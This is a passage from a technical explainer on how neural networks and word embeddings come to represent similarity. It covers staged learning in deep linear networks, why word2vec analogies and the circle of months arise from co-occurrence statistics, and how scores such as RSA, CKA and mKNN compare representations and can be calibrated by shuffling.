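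- all four items together, (1, 1, 1, 1): 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so s = √7 = 2.65;
- animals against plants, (1, 1, −1, −1): 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so s = √3 = 1.73;
- canary against salmon, (1, −1, 0, 0): 3 − 2 = 1, so s = 1;
- oak against rose, (0, 0, 1, −1): also s = 1.

If every mode starts at a strength of 0.001, the first reaches half its final strength at 1.49τ, the second at 2.15τ and the last two at 3.45τ. The network therefore learns first what all four items share, then how animals differ from plants, then how the individual items differ. In a single-layer network that starts from zero, all four modes reach half their final strength at 0.69τ.

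The hidden similarity of two items is a sum over all modes. Each mode contributes a times the product of the two items' entries in v, with v scaled to length 1. The first three columns of numbers below show the canary's hidden similarity to each item after each stage.

| Modes learned | Canary with itself | Canary with salmon | Canary with oak | New fact carried to salmon | New fact carried to oak |
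|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items together | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| + animals against plants | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.21 |
| + individuals | 1.59 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The network starts with one representation for everything, then has one for animals and one for plants, and eventually has four. The table treats each stage as complete before the next begins, which is accurate only when the initial weights are very small. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, in this limit, the network's predictions between steps use only the strongest modes.

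The last two columns show how the similarities affect generalisation. Suppose we teach the network a new fact about the canary, such as that it is warm-blooded, by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. The network then predicts the property for another item with a strength equal to that item's similarity to the canary divided by the canary's similarity to itself. Early in training, the new fact spreads to all the other items. Later it spreads mostly to the salmon, and less strongly than before. Saxe and colleagues compare this to studies of children, whose generalisations also tend to become more specific with age.

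Learning in stages can also make a prediction worse before it gets better. When the network has learned only the first mode, it predicts each property at its average over all items, so it gives "the salmon flies" a value of 0.25. Learning to distinguish animals from plants raises this to 0.5 because half of the animals fly, even though no training example showed a flying salmon. The value drops to 0 only when the network learns to distinguish the canary from the salmon. In the single-layer network, the three contributions of 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5 grow at the same rate, so they always cancel.

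In this example, broad distinctions come before fine ones because they are stronger in the data. Saxe and colleagues found the same pattern in data they generated from an evolutionary tree, where each property passes down the branches with a small chance of changing at each one. But they also built data in which members of a broad category differ so sharply that the finer distinctions have the larger singular values. A network trained on those data learns the finer distinctions first.

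### The objection that people wrote the data

Hinton chose the families and relationships, and people wrote the property lists for the plants and animals. *A tale of two lexica* similarly criticises early neural network models of language for using training sets that did not reflect the statistics of real-world input, and for relying on unsupported assumptions about the form of that input. Either problem could have made the learning method look better or worse than it was.

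The linear theory strengthens this objection. At the end of training, the hidden similarity matrix is the square root of the table of shared-property counts, so multiplying the matrix by itself gives back the counts of 3, 2 and 1. Anyone with the property lists could work out the final similarities without training a network.

Those counts depend on which properties somebody chose to include. If the lists contained every possible property, one for each of the 16 subsets of the four items, then by the ugly duckling theorem any two items would share exactly four. The trained network would treat every pair as equally similar and have no category of animals. The choice of properties therefore partly determined which items the network treated as similar, as the choice of predicates did in SME.

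Even so, nobody specified how similar any two items were. The input codes for canary and salmon were as different as those for canary and oak, and the network came to group the animals only because that reduced its errors in predicting properties. If somebody changed the lists so that the oak moves and the salmon has roots, but left the network's design alone, the network would group the canary with the oak. By the test in the first section, the grouping is learned. Whoever wrote the lists only had to decide the properties of each item, such as whether a canary moves, whereas Copycat's designers had to decide that "successor" could slip to "predecessor".

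The network also doesn't need lists as tidy as these. Saxe and colleagues hid three categories in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features that had no visible structure. Suppose that a category's features occur with probability p in its own items, and that features occur with probability q elsewhere. For a category of K items and F features in a table of N items and M features, they define its coherence as

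C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KF / √(NM).

The network cannot learn the category if C is 1 or less, and learns it better as C rises above 1. When the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features in the experimenters' table has a coherence C of 1.26, so the network can partly recover it. With only 20 items, C falls to 0.63 and the network cannot learn the category. This answers the complaint about clean data better than the complaint about human choice, because the experimenters still planted the categories. Networks trained on ordinary language are a better test of the complaint about human choice. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* reports semantic structure in three types of network trained on more than five million words of speech to children.

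### What carries over to nonlinear networks

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists deep linear networks among the solvable cases that give intuition about realistic ones, as the harmonic oscillator does in physics. Hinton's and Rumelhart's networks were nonlinear. Rumelhart's simulations showed the same broad-to-fine order, but that does not prove that the cause is the same.

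*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. For any one input, such a network is therefore a linear network with some of its units switched off. The researchers trained one to list the properties of items in three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one, a combination that a purely linear network cannot learn. The trained network behaved like four linear pathways, one active in all three contexts and three each active in two. The singular values of the data reaching each pathway again determined how fast it learned, and the predicted error closely matched the real network's error throughout training.

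The match was looser with a second hidden layer. Over 100 runs, the network still learned in stages, but the timing varied because its weights took different amounts of time to line up with the modes in the data. Jarvis and colleagues also warn that their method explains little when a network needs many pathways. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes proving that deeper nonlinear networks learn in stages throughout training as an open problem.

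The similarity of the inputs matters too. In the four-item example, all the inputs are equally different, so only the property lists can make items alike. Photographs, by contrast, already resemble one another before any training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied a network that learns about shape and colour, and measured whether the step from circle to square points in the same direction for red items as for blue ones. This is the relational similarity of the four points in the first section. In their linear model, the cosine between the two steps ends at

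(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here ν is the strength of the pattern that groups red squares with blue circles, divided by the strength of the shape pattern, written νₓ for the inputs and ν_y for the targets. When all the inputs are equally different from one another, νₓ is 1, so a ν_y of 0.25 gives a final cosine of 0.33. If ν_y is 0, the steps become exactly parallel. Networks with a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity approximately follow the linear theory. In ReLU networks, the result depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, so the four-item example probably overstates how much the targets alone determine similarity in a ReLU network trained on images.

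For language models, the evidence on learning order is mixed. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …". By the 20th pass through the data it distinguished animals from plants, while finer classes such as things that live in water appeared between passes 40 and 200. Their proof that stronger modes come first covers only a simplified model trained with squared error, which language models don't normally use. They also built the sentences from a template, so the objection about hand-made data applies here too.

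*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) reports something closer to the opposite order in a model of English and Japanese. The study broke the model's activations into features and sampled 100 of them at each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Features for individual tokens (words or parts of words) became more common first, and features for groups of related words later. This may still be compatible with the theory, which predicts that a network learns strong patterns before weak ones, not necessarily broad ones before fine ones. A frequent word could account for more of the text than a broad category does. Testing that explanation would require measuring the strength of each pattern in the training text.

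*Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked 35 categories of words in the output vectors of Pythia-160M, a small language model. For 33 of them, the largest improvement between neighbouring checkpoints came between training steps 128 and 1,000. The categories therefore appeared fairly suddenly, as the learning curves would suggest. But that period had only four checkpoints, too few to show much about the order in which the model learned the categories.

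## How text statistics produce analogies, circles and curves

The networks in the previous section mostly learned from facts that people had arranged in lists or templates. Word-embedding models learn from ordinary text, such as Wikipedia, and give each word its own vector. They use only how often each pair of words appears close together, so researchers can calculate from the text which similarities a model will learn.

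### From counts of word pairs to vectors

The best-known word-embedding model is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Training raises the inner product, z, of two words' vectors when the words appear within a few words of each other in the text, and lowers z for pairs of words drawn at random. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a pair from the text and log(1 + eᶻ) for a random pair.

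Let Pᵢ be the share of all words that are word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the share of all nearby pairs that consist of words i and j. If words appeared in random order, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that if every pair could have any inner product, the loss would be smallest at z = log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)). This logarithm is the pair's pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is positive for words that appear together more often than chance predicts and negative for words that appear together less often.

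In practice, the inner products can't all reach these values, because the vocabulary has thousands of words and each vector has only a few hundred numbers. Levy and Goldberg's result does not determine which approximation training will find. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this problem for a slightly simplified word2vec. When z is small, the two losses are close to log 2 − z/2 + z²/8 and log 2 + z/2 + z²/8. Pairs from the text occur at a rate of Pᵢⱼ and random pairs at a rate of PᵢPⱼ, so the total loss is smallest when z equals

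M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

M* is a normalised co-occurrence matrix, a table of how much more or less often two words appear together than chance predicts. For most pairs, the entry in M* is close to the PMI. Two words that appear together three times as often as chance predicts have an entry of 1 and a PMI of 1.10. But if two words never appear together, their entry is −2 and their PMI is minus infinity.

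M* is a sum of eigenmodes, λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …, which are like the modes in the previous section except that both patterns in a mode are the same pattern over words. If training gives every pair of words equal weight, the best vectors of length d come from the d strongest modes. The kth number in the vector for word i is

wᵢₖ = vₖ(i) · √|λₖ|,

where vₖ(i) is the word's entry in mode k. A model that starts from very small random weights learns these modes one at a time, strongest first, just as the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues do. On Wikipedia, the three strongest modes correspond to people's names (common in biographies), government and geography. By the 100th mode, the words closest to it have no obvious theme.

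Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of length 200. They used questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?"

| Method | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
| Strongest modes of M*, computed directly | 66.3% |
| Least-squares fit to PMI, with negative values set to 0 | 50.6% |
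| Least-squares fit to PMI | 8.4% |

Computing the modes of M* directly therefore works almost as well as training word2vec. The fit to PMI does badly because the most extreme PMI values belong to pairs of words that almost never appear together, and fitting those pairs takes most of the vectors' capacity. All five methods used the same text, so the differences between them come from the designers, who decide how much rare pairs count when they choose the loss.

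### Why king − man + woman is close to queen

To complete the analogy, one subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman" and looks for the nearest word. The method gives "queen" when the step from man to woman matches the step from king to queen. This match is the simple relational similarity from the first section. The loss doesn't reward matching steps, so their presence needs an explanation.

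Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, treat each word as a list of attributes, each either +1 or −1. They assume each attribute affects a word's context independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values are equally common, an attribute multiplies how often two words appear together by 1 + s if they have the same value and by 1 − s if they don't. The number s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute's effect.

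Suppose royalty has a strength of 0.5 and gender 0.2. King and queen share royalty but not gender, so they appear together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. King and woman share neither, so they appear together 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as often as chance predicts.

| Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ | Man | Woman | King | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
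| King | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

This table is the Kronecker product of a 2 × 2 table for royalty and a 2 × 2 table for gender, meaning that every entry is one number from each. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. If two words have values a and b for an attribute, the logarithm of that attribute's factor is a constant plus γab, where γ = ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]. This makes γ 0.55 for royalty and 0.20 for gender, so

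PMI = constant + 0.55 × (product of royalty values) + 0.20 × (product of gender values).

Each of the last two terms is an eigenmode whose pattern over the words consists of their values for that attribute. A word's vector therefore contains +√γ or −√γ for each attribute. The constant adds the same number to every vector, so subtracting one vector from another cancels it.

| | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
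| Man | −0.74 | −0.45 |
| Woman | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| King | 0.74 | −0.45 |
| Queen | 0.74 | 0.45 |

King − man + woman is (0.74 + 0.74 − 0.74, −0.45 + 0.45 + 0.45) = (0.74, 0.45), which is exactly the vector for queen, so the four words form a parallelogram. Korchinski and colleagues prove the same result for any number of attributes, including attributes whose values are not equally common. The vectors are always affine in the attributes, meaning that each coordinate is a constant plus a weighted sum of attribute values. An analogy that holds for the attributes therefore also holds for the vectors.

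The logarithm is essential because the table of raw ratios has an extra mode for the product of royalty and gender, with a strength of 0.4, compared with 2 for royalty and 0.8 for gender. If the vectors include all these modes, king − man + woman is closer to king (a distance of 1.10) than to queen (1.26), so the answer is "king". M* is close enough to the logarithm that its extra mode has a strength of only 0.03.

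An earlier explanation, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), proved when analogies hold exactly, but one of its conditions was that the vectors reproduce the whole word-context matrix. Real vectors have far too few dimensions to do that. The attribute model explains why vectors with few dimensions can still be enough for analogies, and why vectors with very few fail. If the vectors had room for only the royalty mode, for example, king and queen would have the same vector.

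### How accuracy changes with the number of dimensions

Korchinski and colleagues tested the model on Mikolov's set of 19,544 analogies, such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats", using Wikipedia and a 10,000-word vocabulary. Accuracy rose quickly over the first dimensions. It was always higher with logarithms than with raw ratios, and with logarithms it levelled off at high dimension.

A similar difference appeared in simulated vocabularies with eight attributes. The logarithmic version reached 100% accuracy once the vectors had eight dimensions, regardless of the attributes' strengths. With raw ratios, extra dimensions eventually reduced accuracy when the attributes varied widely in strength, because those dimensions brought in modes for products of attributes. The logarithmic version also performed very well in a vocabulary that contained only 15% of the 4,096 possible combinations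 of 12 attributes, even with random noise in the counts.

In real text, steps for the same relation are only roughly parallel. The 2025 paper by Karkada and colleagues compared about 30 steps, such as the one from "going" to "went", for each of several relations. The steps for each relation resembled one shared direction plus random noise. As the vectors grew longer, the shared direction first became stronger relative to the noise, then weaker.

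Accuracy can stay high even as the noise grows. Adding dimensions also moves words further apart, so "Tokyo" can remain the word nearest to Japan + Paris − France despite the larger error. The standard test also excludes the three words in the question as answers. In the four-word example, this rule would hide the raw table's mistake by ruling out "king". A high score therefore doesn't prove that the steps are close to parallel.

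### Why months form a circle

Months, years and places differ by degree, so two-valued attributes do not describe them well. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) replace the attributes with a position, such as the time of year. They score each pair of months by how often the two appear together, relative to chance, and assume that this score depends only on the interval between them. January and March would have the same score as June and August. They call this property translation symmetry. It holds well for months on Wikipedia, where the scores fall roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

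To see what this implies, put the months at equal steps along a line from x = −1 to x = 1 and join the ends. Let C(a) be the score for two months separated by a. Now take a wave, cos(kx), that fits a whole number of times into the year, and multiply it by the matrix of scores. The result for the month at x is

Σₐ C(a) cos(k(x + a)) = cos(kx) · Σₐ C(a) cos(ka).

The sine terms cancel because intervals of a and −a have the same score. The result is the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on the month, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same argument works for sin(kx), which has the same strength. The modes therefore come in pairs, and the pair cos(πx) and sin(πx) puts the months in order around a circle. The next pair goes round twice a year, and so on.

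For an exponential score of width σ, the amplitude of the nth pair is

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), where kₙ = πn.

A width of 1 corresponds to half a year, and gives these amplitudes, up to a common scale:

| Cycles per year | Calculation | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(2/10.87) | 0.43 |
| 2 | √(2/40.48) | 0.22 |
| 3 | √(2/89.83) | 0.15 |

This formula is for many closely spaced dates. For 12 months, the exact version gives 0.43, 0.23 and 0.17. Slower waves have larger amplitudes, which is why a plot of the two strongest dimensions shows a circle. A third dimension adds part of the twice-yearly wave and bends the circle into a saddle.

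### Why years form a rippled curve

Years do not wrap around, so a wave no longer has to fit into the period a whole number of times. Karkada and colleagues solved this case exactly for exponential scores. The modes are still waves, apart from a constant, but the ends of the period now determine their wavelengths. For a width of 1, the first three modes have k = 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91 and amplitudes of 0.63, 0.41 and 0.28.

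The strongest coordinate, proportional to sin(2.03x), rises through most of the period. The next is high in the middle and low near both ends. Plotted together, the two form an open horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples in other dimensions. A curve like this, along which a graded concept varies, is called a representation manifold.

A weighted sum of a vector's coordinates can often approximate the year because a weighted sum of these slow waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for evenly spaced points, the error shrinks as the vector includes more waves. They found that it shrank at the predicted rate in the vectors for years from 1900 to 2020.

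### How well the theory matches real models

Karkada and colleagues computed word embeddings from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months formed a circle and the years formed a curve, as the theory predicted. The theory also gave the right wavelengths and relative amplitudes, but usually not the overall scale.

The researchers also examined the last-token activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The activations for months and years had the same shapes. US states are too unevenly spaced for an exact formula, so the researchers calculated the modes numerically, assuming that the scores depended only on distance. The broad patterns matched those in the word embeddings, Gemma and EmbeddingGemma, a model that produces vectors for whole texts. The evidence for the two larger models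 consists mainly of plots.

Some of the mismatches have clear causes. "May" lies off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb. The same happens in Gemma when the prompt contains only the month, but the longer prompt moves "May" closer to its place on the circle. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles are about them.

Other mismatches come from the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces before Gemma processes it. The tokeniser splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations. Among the states, the strongest pattern separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and the researchers left this pattern out of the comparison. Designers chose the tokeniser, so they supplied these similarities, even though the circle and the curve reflect the text.

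### Removing the pairs that exemplify a relation

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether the parallelogram depends on sentences that mention a king and a queen together. They deleted such sentences from a large collection of web text and retrained a version of word2vec with 300-dimensional vectors. For each relation, they deleted every sentence containing one of its pairs, such as Lisbon and Portugal. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's vocabulary, such as Lisbon and Oman. They repeated both versions, replacing the deleted sentences with ones that contained the words separately, to keep the word counts about the same.

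| Accuracy (%) | Original text | Delete pairs | Replace pairs | Delete any two words | Replace any two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six relations | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| Nationality (Greece, Greek) | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
| World capitals (Muscat, Oman) | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |

Most of the accuracy remained, even in the strict version. On a second test set with 20 relations, the average fell from 18.3% to between 13.3% and 16.4%. Chiang and colleagues call the overall loss marginal, which is fair for nationalities but not for world capitals, where accuracy fell by about a third or more. One possible reason is that gender affects the contexts of many words, while the link between Muscat and Oman affects few words besides those two.

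Korchinski and colleagues ran a related test on the co-occurrence matrix itself. They set the PMI of each matching pair to 0, as if the two words appeared together as often as chance predicts, and accuracy on Wikipedia hardly changed.

The four-word example shows why. King and queen have a PMI of log 1.2 = 0.18, and so do man and woman. Setting both to 0 lowers the strength of the royalty mode from 2.20 to 2.01, raises that of the gender mode from 0.81 to 0.99, and adds a weak mode of strength 0.18 for the product of the two, but the pattern of each mode stays the same. Vectors that use only the royalty and gender modes therefore still form a parallelogram.

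In a larger vocabulary the effect is smaller still. The strength of the gender mode grows in proportion to the number of words, because "king" also appears more often with every other masculine word and less often with every feminine one. But each word has only one counterpart to remove. With d attributes and 2ᵈ words, the mode strengths are on the order of 2ᵈ, and Korchinski and colleagues prove that the removal changes them by at most the order of √(2ᵈ). For eight attributes, 2ᵈ is 256 and √(2ᵈ) is 16.

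### Removing the sentences where months meet

The abstract of the 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues describes a similar test as removing every sentence in which two months appear together. The experiment only set every entry between two months in the matrix to 0. This is milder, because deleting the sentences would also have removed evidence about how each month appears with other words.

With vectors of length 1,000, the months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the values the researchers had erased. This depends on the vectors' limited length, because in the simplified theory, vectors long enough to reproduce the whole matrix would also reproduce the zeros. Shorter vectors keep only the strongest modes, and words other than the months determine those modes.

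Many words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable, the time of year t, and suppose that each word i is most common around its own time tᵢ. Its frequency at time t is P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)], where g peaks at 0. Averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the interval between the two words' times. Translation symmetry therefore extends from the months to all seasonal words. The strength of the yearly waves grows with the number of such words, while the experiment erased only 12 × 12 = 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the vectors hardly change.

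The researchers checked this by building a matrix from only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again with the entries between months set to zero. The months still came out in the right order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the order disappeared. Adding more words reduced the error, and strongly seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones.

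The network therefore learns January's similarity to February mainly from how seasonal words appear throughout the training text, rather than from sentences that mention both months. Changing that similarity by editing the text would require changing how those words appear throughout.

### What pairwise statistics leave unexplained

The exact results rely on simplifications. The formula for the vectors assumes that training weights all word pairs equally. For arbitrary weights, finding the best approximation is computationally hard, and no general formula is known. The simplest version of the wave theory also assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia it has about as many negative ones as positive. Karkada and colleagues extend the theory to cover negative eigenvalues, which explain why their predictions usually get the overall scale wrong.

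The attribute model does not easily account for words with several meanings, such as "bank", or for attributes that form a hierarchy. Other researchers have found regular geometric structure for hierarchies in language models, and Karkada and colleagues say this structure remains unexplained.

The gap between word embeddings and language models is larger. A table of unordered word pairs gives the same counts for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", while a language model can use word order. Karkada and colleagues suggest that pairwise statistics still shape a language model's representations, citing studies in which language models learned simple correlations between tokens before complex ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also connect the two cases by deriving concepts in a simplified next-token predictor from the principal components of training-text statistics. Their model learns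 the strongest components first under some losses, but it learns all of them at the same time under a suitably weighted squared error.

Nobody in these studies retrained a language model on altered text, as Chiang and colleagues did with word2vec. Gemma's circle of months fits the co-occurrence explanation, but a direct test would be to retrain the model on text with different seasonal statistics and see whether the circle changed.

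The right statistics in the text may also not be enough for a model to use an analogy. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on an artificial task and found that they learned the facts first, then how to combine them, and only later how to draw analogies between categories. The ability to draw analogies appeared after the vectors for entities in different categories had lined up. It depended strongly on the data and on training settings such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, and larger models were not consistently better at it.

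## Measuring and comparing similarity structures

The evidence that months form the same circle in Gemma as in word embeddings consists mainly of plots. Measuring the match is harder because the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, and the coordinates of one don't correspond to those of the other. Researchers therefore compare the relations between items instead of their coordinates. They give both systems the same items, measure how close the items are to one another in each system, and calculate how well the two patterns agree.

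### Three scores and what they ignore

Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the two systems' representations of item i.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses distances. The analyst calculates the distance d between every pair of items in each system, ranks the distances from smallest to largest, and correlates the two sets of ranks:

RSA = correlation of rank d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with rank d(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all pairs i < j.

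Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products. The analyst subtracts the average representation from every vector in each system, then computes the similarity matrices K and L, where Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ. The score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Linear CKA is the cosine between the two similarity matrices, with each matrix treated as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1. Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with a different kernel.

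Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only each item's closest neighbours. If Nₓ(i) and N_y(i) are the sets of the k items nearest to item i in the two systems, then

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ N_y(i)| / k,

which is the average share of neighbours that the systems have in common.

| Score | What it compares | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (with ordinary distances) | The order of all the distances | Any change that keeps this order, including shifts, rotations and uniform scaling |
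| CKA | The relative sizes of all the inner products | Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling |
| mKNN | Each item's k nearest neighbours | Any change that keeps every item's set of neighbours |

### A rectangle on which the scores disagree

Suppose four items lie at the corners of a rectangle, at (±1.1, ±1). Each item is 2 away from the item above or below it, 2.2 from the item beside it and 2.97 from the item diagonally opposite. Stretching the rectangle sideways, so that its corners are at (±10, ±1), changes these distances to 2, 20 and 20.1. The order of the distances stays the same, so RSA is 1. Each item also keeps the same nearest neighbours, so mKNN is 1 for any k.

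The inner products change much more:

| Inner product of an item with | Itself | The item above or below | The item beside it | The item diagonally opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rectangle | 2.21 | 0.21 | −0.21 | −2.21 |
| Stretched rectangle | 101 | 99 | −99 | −101 |

In the stretched rectangle, each item's inner product with the item above or below it is almost as large as its inner product with itself, so the four items have become two tight clusters. CKA between the two rectangles is only 0.78.

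The scores can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the two items on the right of the stretched rectangle swap places, CKA between the old and new arrangements is 0.9999, because the two clusters still contain the same items. But each item's second-nearest neighbour has changed, so mKNN with k = 2 and RSA both fall to 0.5. A high CKA can therefore reflect a few large distances and give little information about the finer similarities that determine which known item a new one most resembles.

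### Why wide and deep networks score higher

Unrelated representations can have a CKA of 0.5, which could be mistaken for moderate agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the baseline CKA for unrelated representations grows with d/n, where d is the layer's width (its number of activations) and n is the number of items. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so each item has a large inner product with itself and small ones with all the others. The similarity matrices of two such representations therefore both have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and this shared pattern raises their CKA.

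If activations are independent random numbers with equal variance, the expected numerator of the CKA formula divided by its expected denominator is d/(n + d), where d is the layer's width and n is the number of inputs. This is close to d/n when d is much smaller than n.

The mKNN baseline doesn't depend on width. If the two systems are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in one system has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in the other. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the baselines are:

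| Width | CKA baseline | mKNN baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Activations in real networks vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the CKA baseline but does not remove it. Width also inflates the score of related representations. Gröger and colleagues prove this for pairs of random representations with a shared component. With a fixed number of items, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the relation.

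This matters for separating supplied from learned similarity because designers choose a network's width. An experimenter who widens two networks and sees their CKA rise might conclude that the wider design made their similarity structures more alike, when only the baseline had changed.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layer of one network to compare with which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by chance, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. The scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real difference is smaller, but deeper networks still have more chances to score well. In simulations by Gröger and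 colleagues, the best CKA between unrelated networks rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128.

### Correcting a score by shuffling the items

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring how high the score gets when the items no longer match. They use 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level:

1. Compute the score with the items correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the order of the items in one system, so that the representation of a cat in one might be paired with that of a bridge in the other. Compute the score again.
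3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 200 shuffled scores.
4. Sort all 201 scores from lowest to highest, including the original. The threshold τ is the 191st, because 95% of 201, rounded up, is 191.
5. Compute the p-value, which is 1 plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the original, divided by 201.
6. If the original score s is no higher than τ, set the calibrated score to 0. Otherwise set it to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), so that perfect agreement still scores 1.

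Shuffling breaks the correspondence between the systems but leaves the distances within each system unchanged, so the shuffled scores have the same width baseline as the original. Suppose two pairs of networks both have a CKA of 0.60. If the threshold is 0.52 for the wide pair and 0.10 for the narrow pair, their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.56.

When the result is the best score over many pairs of layers, the analyst has to repeat the whole search after each shuffle, by applying the same shuffle to every layer of one network, scoring all the pairs again and keeping the best score. The 200 best scores, one from each shuffle, then set the threshold. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the best still gave inflated scores in the simulations.

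The procedure works with any score, whereas earlier corrections applied only to particular ones. When Gröger and colleagues used it to compare image and language models, most of the apparent convergence in CKA disappeared, but the convergence in mKNN remained. The procedure assumes that any item could have been paired with any other. If the items come in groups, such as several frames from each of several videos, the shuffles have to preserve the groups. The calibrated score has no natural scale, so 0.3 on CKA and 0.3 on mKNN do not mean the same amount of agreement.

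### How the choice of items affects the result

Calibration cannot correct for a poor choice of items, because the shuffled scores use the same items. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used vowels to measure how much this choice matters. Two resonances of the vocal tract, which software can estimate from a recording, give each vowel a position in a plane. The researchers could therefore compare networks with an arrangement that did not come from any of them.

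They used RSA to compare this arrangement with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. The median score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for sound features computed without learning, and 0.50 for untrained networks. But switching to a different set of vowel categories of the same size changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, more than twice the 0.0545 advantage of training that they wanted to measure. Increasing the number of categories from 5 to 28 changed the gap by only 0.005, so adding categories would not have solved the problem. The ranking of languages depended on these choices, although the ranking of models was stable.

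### Stimuli that look the same after a rotation

Some sets of stimuli are symmetric. Compass directions, for example, form the same circle after any rotation. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two networks can represent such stimuli equally well but have different similarity matrices.

In the simplest example, four units represent a direction. Each unit has a preferred direction, and its activation is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the stimulus, or zero if the cosine is negative. The preferred directions are 90° apart, but the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ.

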